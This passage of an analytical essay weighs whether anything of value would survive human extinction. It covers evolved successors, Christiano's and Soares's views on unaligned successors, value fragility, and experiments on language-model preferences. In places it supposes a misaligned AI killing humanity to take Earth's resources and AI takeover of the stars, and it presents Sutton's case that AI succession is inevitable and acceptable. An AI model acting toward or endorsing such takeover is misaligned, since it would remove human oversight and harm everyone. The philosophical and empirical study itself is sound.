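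Mills and colleagues also attribute humans' late appearance to how long the air took to gain enough oxygen, without assuming that humans were improbable. People can live permanently only where there is at least about 53% to 59% as much oxygen as at sea level today, and open fires need about 88%. The air did not reliably reach these levels until about 400 million years ago, so no species like ours could have lived here for the first 91% of the Earth's history. On this view, Carter was wrong to assume that life evolves against an unchanging background.

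They do not claim to have refuted Carter. The rise of oxygen might have been improbable, in which case the hard steps would be partly geological. That would make intelligent life rare elsewhere, but it would not prevent intelligence from evolving again on Earth, which already has oxygen. Astronomers may eventually test part of this by looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets, although finding it would not show whether the last step, from clever animals to a technological species, is hard.

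Their case is weaker on that last step. They point out that other animals use tools, solve problems and follow each other's gaze, and that researchers have found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks a precursor in other animals. But crows and dolphins have many of these abilities and no cumulative culture, so the full combination might still be very unlikely. Mills and colleagues add that an industrial civilisation millions of years ago might have left little recognisable evidence. That is a reason not to be certain that humans were first, but not evidence of an earlier civilisation.

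A technological species appeared about 400 million years after the air could first support humans and fire. If the chance of one appearing was the same every year from then on, this single wait is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average wait of anywhere from about 110 million to 16 billion years. Even the upper limit is unreliable, because nobody would be here to do the calculation if the wait had not ended in time.

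### How long the Earth has left

As the Sun brightens, the Earth will warm. Warmth speeds up the weathering of rock, which removes from the air the carbon dioxide that plants need to grow. Most earlier models predicted that land plants would starve in about a billion years, and nearly all large land animals would die with them.

Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024) give a more hopeful estimate in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*. Recent data suggest that weathering depends less on temperature than earlier modellers assumed. If so, carbon dioxide will fall more slowly and even rise for a while, and plants will survive until the heat kills them 1.6 to 1.86 billion years from now. Across all the assumptions they tested, their estimates range from 0.5 to 1.86 billion years.

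The higher figures depend partly on how much heat plants can bear. Earlier studies usually set the limit at 50°C, but Graham and colleagues use 65°C. Their figure comes from a grass that grows in volcanically heated ground. With help from a virus-infected fungus, it stayed healthy through weeks of ten-hour exposures to soil at that temperature. Few large animals could live on a planet that was nearly too hot for this grass, so a technological species would probably have less time than the plants unless it could already cool its surroundings.

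A longer future for the biosphere also reduces the number of hard steps that best fits the Earth's history. If the Earth has been habitable for 4.5 billion years and has R billion left, setting R equal to T/(n + 1) gives the following values:

| Habitable time left (billion years) | Whole window T | Best-fitting n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (until the Sun changes) | 9.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.86 | 6.4 | 2.4 |

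The last column is a poor guide to the true number of hard steps because it rests on one planet. Even if there were five hard steps, about 18% of successful planets would have at least as large a share of their time left as the Earth does in the bottom row.

### Why the cause of extinction matters

Suppose a new technological species has the same chance of appearing every year, and would take an average of τ years to appear if the Earth stayed habitable for ever. The chance that it appears within the remaining time R is

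1 − e^(−R/τ)

Nobody has measured τ. The values below are assumptions, chosen to show how much depends on what survives.

| What survives | Assumed τ | Chance if R is 1 billion years | Chance if R is 1.86 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except humans | 200 million years | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Plants, insects and fish, but no land vertebrates | 1 billion years | 63% | 84% |
| Only microbes | 10 billion years | 10% | 17% |

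A pandemic might kill only humans, leaving apes, crows and elephants, so evolution could start from brains that are already large. A big enough asteroid could kill every land vertebrate, so some other lineage would have to colonise the land or develop intelligence another way. If only microbes survived, evolution would have to produce animals again first.

The chance in the microbe row is probably too high, because the formula treats a series of changes as one. If two changes had to happen in turn, each with an average wait of 5 billion years, the chance of both happening within 1 billion years would be under 2% instead of 10%.

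The pandemic row may also be too optimistic. If Carter was right that the last step to human intelligence is hard, τ could be 10 billion years or more even if every ape survived, and the chance would fall from 99% to 10% or less. Whether he was right matters more than the new estimate of the biosphere's life, because extending R from 1 to 1.86 billion years would less than double the chance.

Whatever killed humanity might also remain. If an AI system killed everyone to use the Earth's resources for something else, it would presumably keep using them, and no other species would get the chance to build a civilisation, however long the biosphere could naturally have lasted.

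Aliens might eventually use the stars that humans would have reached. Soares thinks they probably exist, because humans seem to have evolved early in the history of the universe. If intelligent life is common, he argues, expansionist species will soon occupy most of the available space, so new intelligent species can only arise early. He treats this as weak to moderate evidence, and humans' early arrival could have other explanations. For example, most long-lived stars may be bad places for life. He estimates that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light years away, so they could not take humanity's place for a very long time and would be too late to save anything on Earth.

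### Christiano's simulated civilisation

Even if a successor were certain to evolve, it might do nothing worthwhile with the future. In a 2018 essay about AI, Christiano considered how much people should mind being replaced. He called an AI system aligned if it tries to do what its makers want. He hoped people would build aligned systems, but he asked whether any unaligned ones would make good successors.

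By his demanding standard, an AI is a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If an empty universe is worth nothing and only the results matter, the future under a good successor has to be at least 90% as good as the future under an aligned AI.

Christiano's best candidate was a civilisation that evolved inside a computer. People would simulate the Earth and let evolution run, restarting it if necessary, until it produced intelligent beings with a society slightly less advanced than ours. They would then show these beings the real world and hand it over. Because the simulation could run perhaps a thousand times faster than real time, the beings would soon overtake humans. They would also be safe from ecological disasters, and he thought they would find it easier to build their own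 aligned AI.

He gave several reasons for thinking this might be acceptable, one of which draws on the golden rule. He wants to help people who can do nothing for him because he would want their help if their positions were reversed, and he feels similarly about aliens. If the simulated beings came from the same range of possible civilisations as humans, refusing to give them the world merely because humans were here first would look selfish.

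He then imagined that every civilisation followed the same plan, giving up its own world and receiving another from whoever was simulating it. Christiano thought this exchange would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction. Selfish civilisations would spoil it by accepting a new world while keeping their old one. He therefore proposed testing the simulated beings first and releasing only those who would do the same for others. They would also have to be selective about who received their world, because a civilisation that gave its world to anyone would be no better than a random recipient. If one in ten passed the test, finding a suitable successor would take about ten attempts.

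Christiano also argued from self-interest that humans cannot rule out being in such a simulation themselves, where their generosity is being tested. If they are, being willing to hand over a world might be how they get out.

Finally, he doubted that the value of a civilisation depends on very detailed facts about its history. He asked whether life in the simulation would be worth less if its planets were 10% smaller than real ones, and had only a weak intuition that such changes would not matter much. The example is limited evidence, because a change in planet size is unlike a change from parental care to the habits of a hive. Adopting a hive's habits could alter what the inhabitants want.

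### Objections to the plan

Christiano himself called the plan implausible and "completely insane", and nobody has enough computing power to try it. But some of the objections would apply even if it were practical.

A critic replied that the test might be as hard as aligning an AI. To learn whether the simulated beings would hand over their world, the testers would have to predict what the beings would do with powerful computers of their own, including whom they would simulate. The testers would not have enough computing power to run that whole process, so they would have to guess from partial evidence, and people know very little about how alien societies behave. Christiano answered that the testers could run many smaller trials, recreate the expected results of the beings' experiments, and recruit some of the beings to explain the others. These methods might expose careless selfishness,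 but beings who suspected a test would have a good reason to act generously until it ended.

Another critic thought Christiano was counting the same intuition twice. People who already care about aliens for their own sake may end up too generous if they also accept the argument that they should be generous because others in their position would be. Christiano agreed that this argument partly explains away the direct concern for aliens, though he was willing to endorse some double counting.

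The plan might also cause suffering. Evolution on Earth involved hundreds of millions of years of predation and disease. If simulated animals can feel, rerunning evolution would repeat this on a vast scale, and each restart would add more. Christiano's comparison with a 10% risk of extinction does not include this suffering.

Some readers objected that a successor good enough to be acceptable would share human values, and so would be aligned in every way that mattered. This dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Christiano's simulated beings would not be trying to do what humans want. If they made a future that humans liked, it would only be because both had evolved in similar ways. His essay is therefore relevant to a new species on Earth, which would not be trying to please humans either.

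The most reassuring part of Christiano's plan is that he could test several civilisations and choose among them. Nobody would be left to test a species that took humanity's place, so the Earth would go to whichever one evolved first.

He guessed that handing control to the right kind of unaligned successor would recover about a quarter of the expected value lost by building unaligned AI, but said that further thought could lower this estimate to zero or raise it above 90%. He regarded such a handover as a fallback and thought an aligned AI would be a better choice than even a probably good successor, because people who keep control can go on thinking and change their minds.

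### Soares's odds

In 2022 Soares compared the futures that different kinds of agents might create. Rob Bensinger expanded the essay from Soares's draft and their conversations. Soares considered how well each kind of agent would use all the stars that humans could in principle reach, and Bensinger asked him to sort the results into seven categories.

| Outcome | Meaning | Humans, never disturbed by aliens | Humans who may meet aliens |
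|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling space with splendid human civilisations | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling space with fairly happy lives like those of 2022 | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious "meh" | Worse than that but no worse than empty space, with much conscious experience | 7% | 15% |
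| Unconscious "meh" | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than empty space | 1% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | about 0% | about 0% |

Soares gave the figures as odds, converted here to rounded percentages, and called them "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff". Both columns assume that humans never develop advanced AI or greatly increase their own intelligence, which he considers unrealistic. He thinks that humans without superintelligence (intelligence far beyond the human level) would probably lose their part of the universe to someone who had it. The last column combines a 20% chance that humans keep control, a 50% chance that evolved aliens take over, and a 30% chance that the takeover is by a misaligned alien-built AI, meaning one that does not want what its makers would ideally have wanted.

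If misaligned AI nearly always produces an unconscious "meh" outcome, as he believes, these weights imply the following odds for the aliens alone: about a 40% chance that a random species creates a pretty good future, about a 50% chance of one of the two "meh" outcomes, and only a few per cent each for utopias and dystopias. These numbers are approximate because his odds were already rounded, but they fit his remark that most alien futures would look "pretty good" or "meh" to humans.

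The aliens have one advantage in this comparison, which is superintelligent AI that does what they want, whereas the humans have only their own brains. Soares still suspects, without much confidence, that the humans would do better by orders of magnitude. He expects them to spread slowly through space, as groups leave failing societies and try again elsewhere. If they could not leave, he thinks they might well get stuck in a bad society and never make much use of the stars.

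Whether his odds imply a gap of that size depends on how much better a utopia is than a pretty good future. Under those odds, the humans have an 82% chance of one kind of utopia or the other, and the aliens have perhaps a 4% chance. If a utopia is worth twice as much as a pretty good future, and the other outcomes are worth nothing, the humans' prospects are worth between three and four times the aliens'. If a utopia is worth a hundred times as much, the humans' prospects are worth about twenty times the aliens'.

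### Why he ranks most aliens below humans

Soares expects many intelligent species to lack sentience. He thinks humans' concern for a wide range of others depended on unusual conditions, including that natural selection had too little time to narrow their sympathies again. In the online discussion *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a commenter summarizes Yudkowsky's similar view as perhaps a 5% chance that aliens would be nice and about a 0% chance that AI systems built by machine learning would be.

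A more general reason is that he thinks good values are complicated. He hopes for a future full of strange minds as well as human ones, an outlook he calls cosmopolitan, but he still cares what those minds do. His outlook includes friendship, fairness, enjoyment and protection for the weak, and an alien species would have to care about all of these in roughly the right way. A species could get several of them right and still leave out something that most of the value depends on.

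Soares thinks humans can care about every kind of creature without approving of everything each one wants. He imagines intelligent ants who would like to kill humans and lay eggs in their bodies, and who refrain only because a treaty backed by force protects the humans. Humans could still be fond of these ants. But if the ants were about to wipe out a gentler, less advanced species, he thinks humans should bargain for its survival instead of giving up some of their compassion to be fair to the ants.

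He guesses that more alien species would be like distant relatives, with strange but admirable ways of life, than would fill space with something worthless. He thinks people might decide, after reflection, that even an unconscious species with a fascinating culture was better than empty space. He also believes that meeting aliens would enrich the future, even if humans then controlled fewer stars. But much of this benefit comes from the meeting itself, and a species that replaced humans after their extinction could study their ruins but not befriend them or trade with them.

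Soares ranks misaligned AI well below the aliens. Evolution selected both aliens and humans for leaving descendants, so he expects their goals to have something in common, whereas engineers train AI to perform tasks. He gives a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of randomly built superintelligent AI systems would be conscious. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues against ranking such systems low by default. Total utilitarianism counts only the sum of well-being and gives no weight to whether an AI shares human preferences. On that view, the value of unaligned AI depends largely on whether it would be less conscious, or create less consciousness, than the alternatives. Someone who accepts this could also judge aliens such as the intelligent ants by how happy they are instead of by how they treat humans.

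### Where Christiano and Soares diverge

Christiano and Soares agree that aligned AI would be best, and both say their estimates could change a great deal. They are also partly describing different successors. Christiano's have passed a test of generosity, while Soares's aliens are picked at random from species that kept control of their own AI. A strict enough test might exclude the murderous ants, and with them much of the disagreement between the two.

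Christiano and Soares disagree mainly about how much the details of history affect value. Christiano's exchange of worlds makes everyone better off only if each civilisation finds a stranger's future almost as good as its own. If each thought a stranger's future worth half as much, it would be giving up half of what it cared about to avoid a 10% risk of losing everything. If Soares is right that the difference is a factor of ten or more, the exchange would be a disaster by every participant's own standards.

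Soares and Christiano also put different weight on fairness. Soares values it highly, but he would not give weaker aliens a third of humanity's stars to equalise their shares, because he expects humans to do more good with them. Christiano is more willing to ask what rule humans would want if they did not know which civilisation they belonged to. By that test, a preference for human control looks like the bias that every other species would have in its own favour. Soares can answer that people have only their own values to judge by, including their belief in fairness. On Street's view of value, this answer is correct, but the ants could defend their own values in the same way.

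A new species on Earth would be a less extreme case than a random alien, because it would descend from animals humans know. If those animals were social mammals or birds, Christiano's assumption that successors resemble humans in most of what matters would be more plausible. If they were insects, Soares's ants would be the better comparison.

The expected loss from human extinction depends on how likely a successor is and how valuable its future would be. Let V be the value of humanity's future, q the chance that another civilisation arises, and s the value of that civilisation's future as a fraction of V. If humans never return, the expected loss is V(1 − qs). With q at 63%, as in the case where no land vertebrates survive, and s at a half, the loss is about 69% of V. If a successor is 99% likely but s is only a hundredth, the loss is still about 99% of V. If the successor would create more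 misery than happiness, s is negative, and a higher chance of a successor makes extinction worse.

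## AI and posthuman successors as carriers of human values

A species that evolved after human extinction would inherit only ruins from people. But people might also have successors that they made or gradually became, such as enhanced humans, computer copies of human brains, or AI systems trained on human writing. These could carry human values forward without evolving them again. How much would survive depends on the kind of successor, and on whether "values" means what people care about, the worth of their lives, or their moral codes.

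### What each successor could inherit

Enhanced humans would be descendants who had changed themselves by editing genes, taking drugs or connecting their brains to machines. They would start with human attachments, feelings and moral codes, so all three kinds of value could pass to them, but these could be lost gradually. If each generation kept 99% of what the previous one valued, about 37% would remain after 100 generations. At 95%, less than 1% would remain. These figures overstate the danger because some changes, such as the abolition of slavery, are not losses. People could also notice a loss and reverse it if they still wanted to, but children whose parents had edited out grief might not notice that anything was missing.

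An emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to respond as that brain would. Nobody has emulated a person. In 2024 researchers published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram does not show everything each neuron does. An accurate emulation would love the same people as the original and accept the same moral code. Philosophers dispute whether running the right computation is enough for experience, and therefore whether an emulation's life could go well or badly. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson predicted that most emulations would be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people. If he is right, the future would inherit the values of a very narrow sample of people.

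A language model is an AI system that learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Its makers then adjust it, often using people's ratings of its answers. This training passes on moral codes most easily, because people write them down, and it passes on what people care about only as far as their writing reveals it.

| Successor | What people care about | Lives that can go well or badly | Moral codes |
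|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced humans | Yes, unless later changes remove it | Yes, unless a change removes sentience | Yes, through teaching |
| Emulated brains | Yes, if the copy is accurate | Only if a computation can be sentient | Yes, if the copy is accurate |
| Language models | Partly, as far as text reveals it | Disputed | Yes as text, though they may not guide action |

Imitating a value, possessing it and being sentient usually go together in people, but they can occur separately. Someone possesses a value if it guides their choices in many situations, including when nobody has asked about it. A swindler can imitate kindness without possessing it, and a mouse is probably sentient without having any human moral code. An AI system might reliably act on a value without feeling anything.

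### Why one missing value could ruin the rest

Yudkowsky (2009) argued in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it derive, reliably and in detail, from human morals and the standards people use to revise them. He would welcome a galaxy of beings who looked nothing like people and enjoyed things he could not imagine. But he thought such a future would come about only if someone who wanted it worked to create it.

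His main example is boredom. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values except the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best experience it can and replays it forever. Suppose that, by human standards, the first hour of an experience is worth 1, the second hour of the same experience 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. A million hours of one experience are then worth about 14, while a million hours of different experiences are worth a million. A mind without boredom would count every repetition at full value, so it would give up all the variety for an experience even slightly better than the others.

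Yudkowsky describes two other minds, each missing one human value. The first wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but does not care whether it really has. The second places no value on experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to enjoy them. He says he does not know whether the second kind of mind is possible.

The argument depends on how the parts of value combine. If the worth of a future is the sum of ten equal parts, losing one removes a tenth of it, but if the parts multiply, losing any one reduces the total to zero. Yudkowsky claims only that several omissions would each ruin everything, and accepts that others would not.

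He expects some readers to reply that boredom evolved because it is useful, so any successful mind would have it. He answers that useful exploration ends. A gambler facing a row of slot machines should try enough of them to find the one that pays best, then play that one for the rest of the night. People want novelty even when it is no longer useful. Something like boredom may still be common among evolved animals, but an AI system does not share their ancestry. Rebecca Meagher and Georgia Mason found in 2012 that mink in bare cages were quicker than mink in richer ones to approach all sorts of stimuli, including unpleasant ones.

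Greater intelligence would not fix the omission either. A mind with no taste for variety has no reason to give itself one, since by its own standards nothing is wrong. If such minds replaced everyone who cared about variety, no one left would want to bring it back.

*Value is Fragile* mostly states this conclusion and refers readers to years of earlier blog posts for the reasoning. Its examples assume that one mind controls everything and pushes its goals to the extreme. If many minds shared the future, some might protect what others ignored. Someone who thinks only pleasure has value could also deny that the endless repetition is a loss, as long as the experience is blissful and feels new each time.

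### Hanson's objection

Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on superintelligence. Hanson reads them as arguing that nobody can predict from a mind's training or selection what it will want in new circumstances, and that joyful or otherwise valuable minds are too rare for training to produce one by luck. He objects that this reasoning applies to any descendants who change through selection or training, including biological ones. If it were sound, people's distant descendants would also be joyless and would kill anyone weaker than themselves.

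Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it might change faster, or because human desires are less pliable. He replied that culture also changes values quickly and makes people quite pliable, and he saw no reason to measure the speed of change in years rather than by how much the creatures experience. He thinks joy is probably common among minds, and that training reveals at least something about what a mind will want. People might also have a long time to observe AI systems and reward good behaviour, instead of having to get everything right at the start.

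A commenter on his post answered with an analogy. Most ways of banging iron together do not produce a working engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will eventually stop it working, but an engineer who understands the engine can improve it. On this view, descendants can change a great deal if people who care about joy and friendship guide the changes.

This reply answers the charge that Yudkowsky condemns all change, but it implies that unguided change in human descendants is dangerous too. History is mildly reassuring about this danger. A European from the year 1000 might be horrified by modern divorce and unbelief, but would recognise friendship, children's games and songs. Culture has changed enormously since then while brains have hardly changed, so the example supports Hanson's view of cultural descendants much more than his view of minds with a different design.

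### Barnett and Sutton on AI successors

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks that AI systems could create a lot of value even if they did not share human goals. He assumes total utilitarianism and notes that people can get real satisfaction from buying a luxury watch, though the watch matters no more in itself than a paperclip. A civilisation of conscious paperclip makers might likewise enjoy its work, and under that view its enjoyment would have value. Barnett expects consciousness to arise often in complex minds, partly because it seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans.

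He also doubts that AI under human control would do much better by utilitarian standards than AI pursuing its own goals. Few people are total utilitarians, and people usually bring conscious creatures into existence for other purposes, such as food. He expects AI that serves people to work mostly on producing consumer goods. In either case, whether the AI workers were conscious would depend mainly on whether conscious or non-conscious ones were cheaper to run. Systems that learned from human data would probably also absorb many human ideas about what matters.

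Barnett concludes that, for a total utilitarian, the value of aligning AI with human preferences is very uncertain and could be close to zero. He does not conclude that human extinction would be acceptable. Aligned AI would probably protect people alive today and improve their lives, which he thinks matters a great deal.

Barnett's argument fails for utilitarians who value only experiences if the paperclip makers have none. Conscious paperclip makers might still produce little happiness, since they might work to avoid pain instead of for enjoyment, or a single mind might run all the factories. People who want to create happy lives could also produce far more happiness than an economy that does so by accident. Suppose they control 1% of all resources and produce 1,000 times as much happiness per unit. They would then produce ten times as much happiness as that economy would with all the resources.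 Barnett can reply that some AI systems might be utilitarians too, perhaps in a larger proportion than people are.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards by trial and error, defends the succession itself. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that it is inevitable because no single authority can hold humanity to one plan, researchers will eventually understand intelligence and will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will tend to gain power. He sees designed minds as a major new stage in the history of the universe. He thinks people can choose to regard them as offspring and take pride in their achievements, and he would prefer the change to be voluntary.

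Even if succession is inevitable, that does not make it good or show that its timing and form don't matter. The comparison with offspring also assumes that these minds would inherit from people what children inherit from their parents. They might not, since children have brains much like their parents'. Sutton criticises language models for learning from what people have written instead of from their own experience of the world. If AI developed as he would like, it might therefore inherit less from people than today's language models do.

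### Do language models choose consistently?

Experiments can partly show how much of human values language models have inherited. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of these descriptions, repeatedly and in both orders. "Prefer" here means only that a model tends to pick one option over another.

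They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and estimated the chance that a model picks x over y as

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ converts the scaled difference into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and both spreads are 1, the model should pick the better outcome about 76% of the time. The more choices the formula predicts correctly, the more consistent the preferences.

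A utility function predicted the choices of larger AI models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. The rate for the largest models was below 1%. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

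Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar preferences, perhaps because they had learned from overlapping text. They also found values that few people would endorse. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny this if asked directly. A model can therefore endorse equality in what it says and still make choices that contradict it.

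That ratio is less reliable than the cycle counts. The researchers fitted a curve, a ln N + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. A Δb of only 2.3 times a gives a ratio of ten to one, so modest errors in the fitted curves can produce large errors in the exchange rate.

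### Preferences that do not motivate

If a model has a value, that value should affect more than its answers to forced choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the forced choices, and utilities fitted to some of these choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the rest.

They then told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. AI judges compared the results without knowing which outcome was at stake. Across 8,400 comparisons, leaving out ties, work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the models did not do detectably better work for outcomes they preferred.

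The models could have done better work, since their work won 76.8% of comparisons when the prompt urged them to make an effort. When winning would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons against work for no stated cause.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model or affects what it does elsewhere. But the experiment tests only one way a value could show itself. A conscientious translator might work equally hard for two charities while preferring one of them. The results for harmful causes are more informative, because there the outcome did affect the work. That effect could come from a concern to avoid harm or from a trained habit of holding back whenever a request looks harmful, and we can't tell which from the quality of the work.

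### One set of preferences or several?

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) doubt that a single ranking underlies each model's choices. They gave seven open-weight models repeated choices about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. In the dilemmas, a runaway car had to hit one of two people. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

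A model can produce such a cycle by switching between rankings that are each consistent. Suppose it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 to almost 5 across models, and was about 2.6 for the pooled answers of many people. Chawla and colleagues suggest that training on text by millions of people may have left models with a mixture of perspectives instead of one set of values.

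A clash of values could explain the models' inconsistency on moral dilemmas, but some of it may also come from unreliable shortcuts, because the same models were inconsistent about facts. One had an effective number of almost 5 rankings for city populations, which a clash of values would not explain. The results do not contradict the low rate of cycles in the earlier experiment, because the models and questions were different, and cycles are more likely among options that a model values about equally.

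*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently six models could imitate a person's preferences. Each model was given a description of the person's preferences and asked how much flights, apartments and hotels were worth to them in dollars. Suppose a model says the person would pay at most $300 for one flight and $250 for another. If both have the same listed price, the second should have to become $50 cheaper before the person is indifferent between them. When asked directly for that price change, the models often gave answers that conflicted with their earlier valuations, and averaging repeated answers did not remove the conflict. This is a reason to doubt that a written description is enough for a model to stand in for someone, as an accurate emulation could. It does not show that the models misrepresent people, because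 people are inconsistent too.

### Acquired preferences and inherent values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models have acquired preferences but no inherent values. He traces inherent values to how living things keep themselves alive. A cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and dies if it stops. Natural selection eliminates animals that make fatal choices, and the survivors have inherited tests that rule out many such choices in advance. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before being poisoned. Human values grew out of a vast number of such tests, most of them unconscious, and people later added ideas and social norms.

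Language models have no such history. Engineers and users select them for being useful, and a model does nothing to restore its power if the electricity fails. It can imitate human value judgements very well, but Heylighen thinks it has no drive of its own. He therefore sees no reason for it to want to dominate people, and worries more that it will flatter them and reinforce their delusions. He also denies that it can feel anything, because nothing that happens to it helps or threatens a life it is trying to maintain.

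The models in the writing experiment ranked outcomes consistently but did not work harder for the ones they ranked highly, which fits the claim about drives. However, people acquire values too. Nobody is born opposed to slavery, yet someone who learns to oppose it can fully hold that value. An AI system without a survival instinct might still protect itself because it has to keep running to finish a task. Heylighen rejects such arguments when they assume that a mind calculates the best means to a single goal, because no computer could work through all the possibilities. But people can't do that either, and they still protect things they need.

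His view of sentience would divide the successors differently from his view of values. If feeling requires a living process that has to maintain itself, an emulation could have all of a person's preferences and feel nothing. A robot that had to find energy and repair its own body might be sentient without sharing any human values. Someone who thinks the right computation is enough for experience would reject the conclusion about emulations.

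### Does human variety survive in the models?

Human writing contains many ways of seeing the world, and a model could learn from all of it but mainly reproduce the most common ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) examined this using 100 open-ended requests from a collection of about 26,000 that people had made to a chatbot. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, each of which answered every request 50 times. Another program converted each answer into a list of numbers, which they used to score how similar any two answers were, with 1 meaning identical.

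In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores lack a proper comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but two sensible answers to the same request score higher partly because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. For example, a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief can score highly although the ideas differ. Using answers from the original study, they found that pairs with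 different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained.

Rivers were also still common in the re-examination. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% mentioned a river, so two answers picked at random would both mention one about 65% of the time. Many rarer images also appeared, including pickpockets, glaciers and candles, and time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

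Nobody has yet shown that people would do better. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting answers from people online, but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that most came from language models.

Rare ideas may still be recoverable from a model, because even an unlikely metaphor will probably turn up if the model answers often enough. Changing the request can also help. In a test over the twelve topics, asking the models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most models would say, reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. Recovery would become harder if later models learned mainly from earlier models' answers. Ilia Shumailov and his colleagues showed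 in 2024 that such repeated training tends to eliminate rare material first.

AI systems that give similar answers may not have similar values, since two people can write the same motto and want very different things. Homogeneity most directly affects culture. A future full of AI writers might keep common images and lose rarer ones, even if every writer had excellent morals.

### Which values should people pass on?

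The danger discussed so far is that successors would inherit too little. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask whether they might inherit values that people should not trust. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, such as Street's, natural selection plays the role of the pill.

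Some of these arguments challenge only particular values. Philosophers have argued, for example, that evolution discredits people's selfishness, desire for retribution or preference for their own species. If one of these arguments succeeds, an AI that copied human preferences exactly would also copy the mistake. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's demand that human values be inherited in detail, unless the standards for revising morals, which he also wants to preserve, are good enough to reveal the error.

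Dale and Saad point out that telling an AI to follow whatever moral theory is true would not avoid the problem, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement and so open to the same doubt. They regard arguments for such sweeping doubt as the least plausible kind, partly because rejecting an argument may be more reasonable than giving up a large part of what one believes.

A debunking argument could matter even if it is unsound, because an AI might find it convincing and abandon the values its makers had given it. A system that could be argued out of its values this way would probably be vulnerable to other arguments too. An emulation or an enhanced human might also change its mind about its values after reading Street.

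Dale and Saad favour what they call a parliamentary approach. In a moral parliament, several moral views share influence over a decision, usually in proportion to how plausible each one is. This reduces the harm from any single mistaken view, but it cannot correct an error that all the views share. Even if an argument against favouring one's own species persuaded people that they had no good reason to rank humans above other beings, they would still have to decide how an AI should weigh a person against an emulation or another AI.

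## One best kind of value or many in the long-run future

Whoever directs the long-run future, whether people, emulations or AI systems, will have to decide how to use its resources. If they think one kind of life is best, they could fill every habitable place with it and let the others die out. They could also keep many kinds going, including some they think are worse. Their choice will depend partly on whether they think losing a kind of value is bad in itself or only because of the good it contained.

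On the total view, which counts only the sum of well-being, equally happy creatures of another kind would fully make up for such a loss. Several philosophers have tried to say what this view leaves out.

### Parfit on the best things in life

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1986) asked how many people there should be. Suppose that ten billion people have wonderful lives, each worth 100 units of well-being. Two trillion people with lives worth one unit each would have twice the total well-being, so the total view ranks their world higher. Parfit called this implication the Repugnant Conclusion. He imagined that the people in the larger population never suffer but have only "muzak and potatoes".

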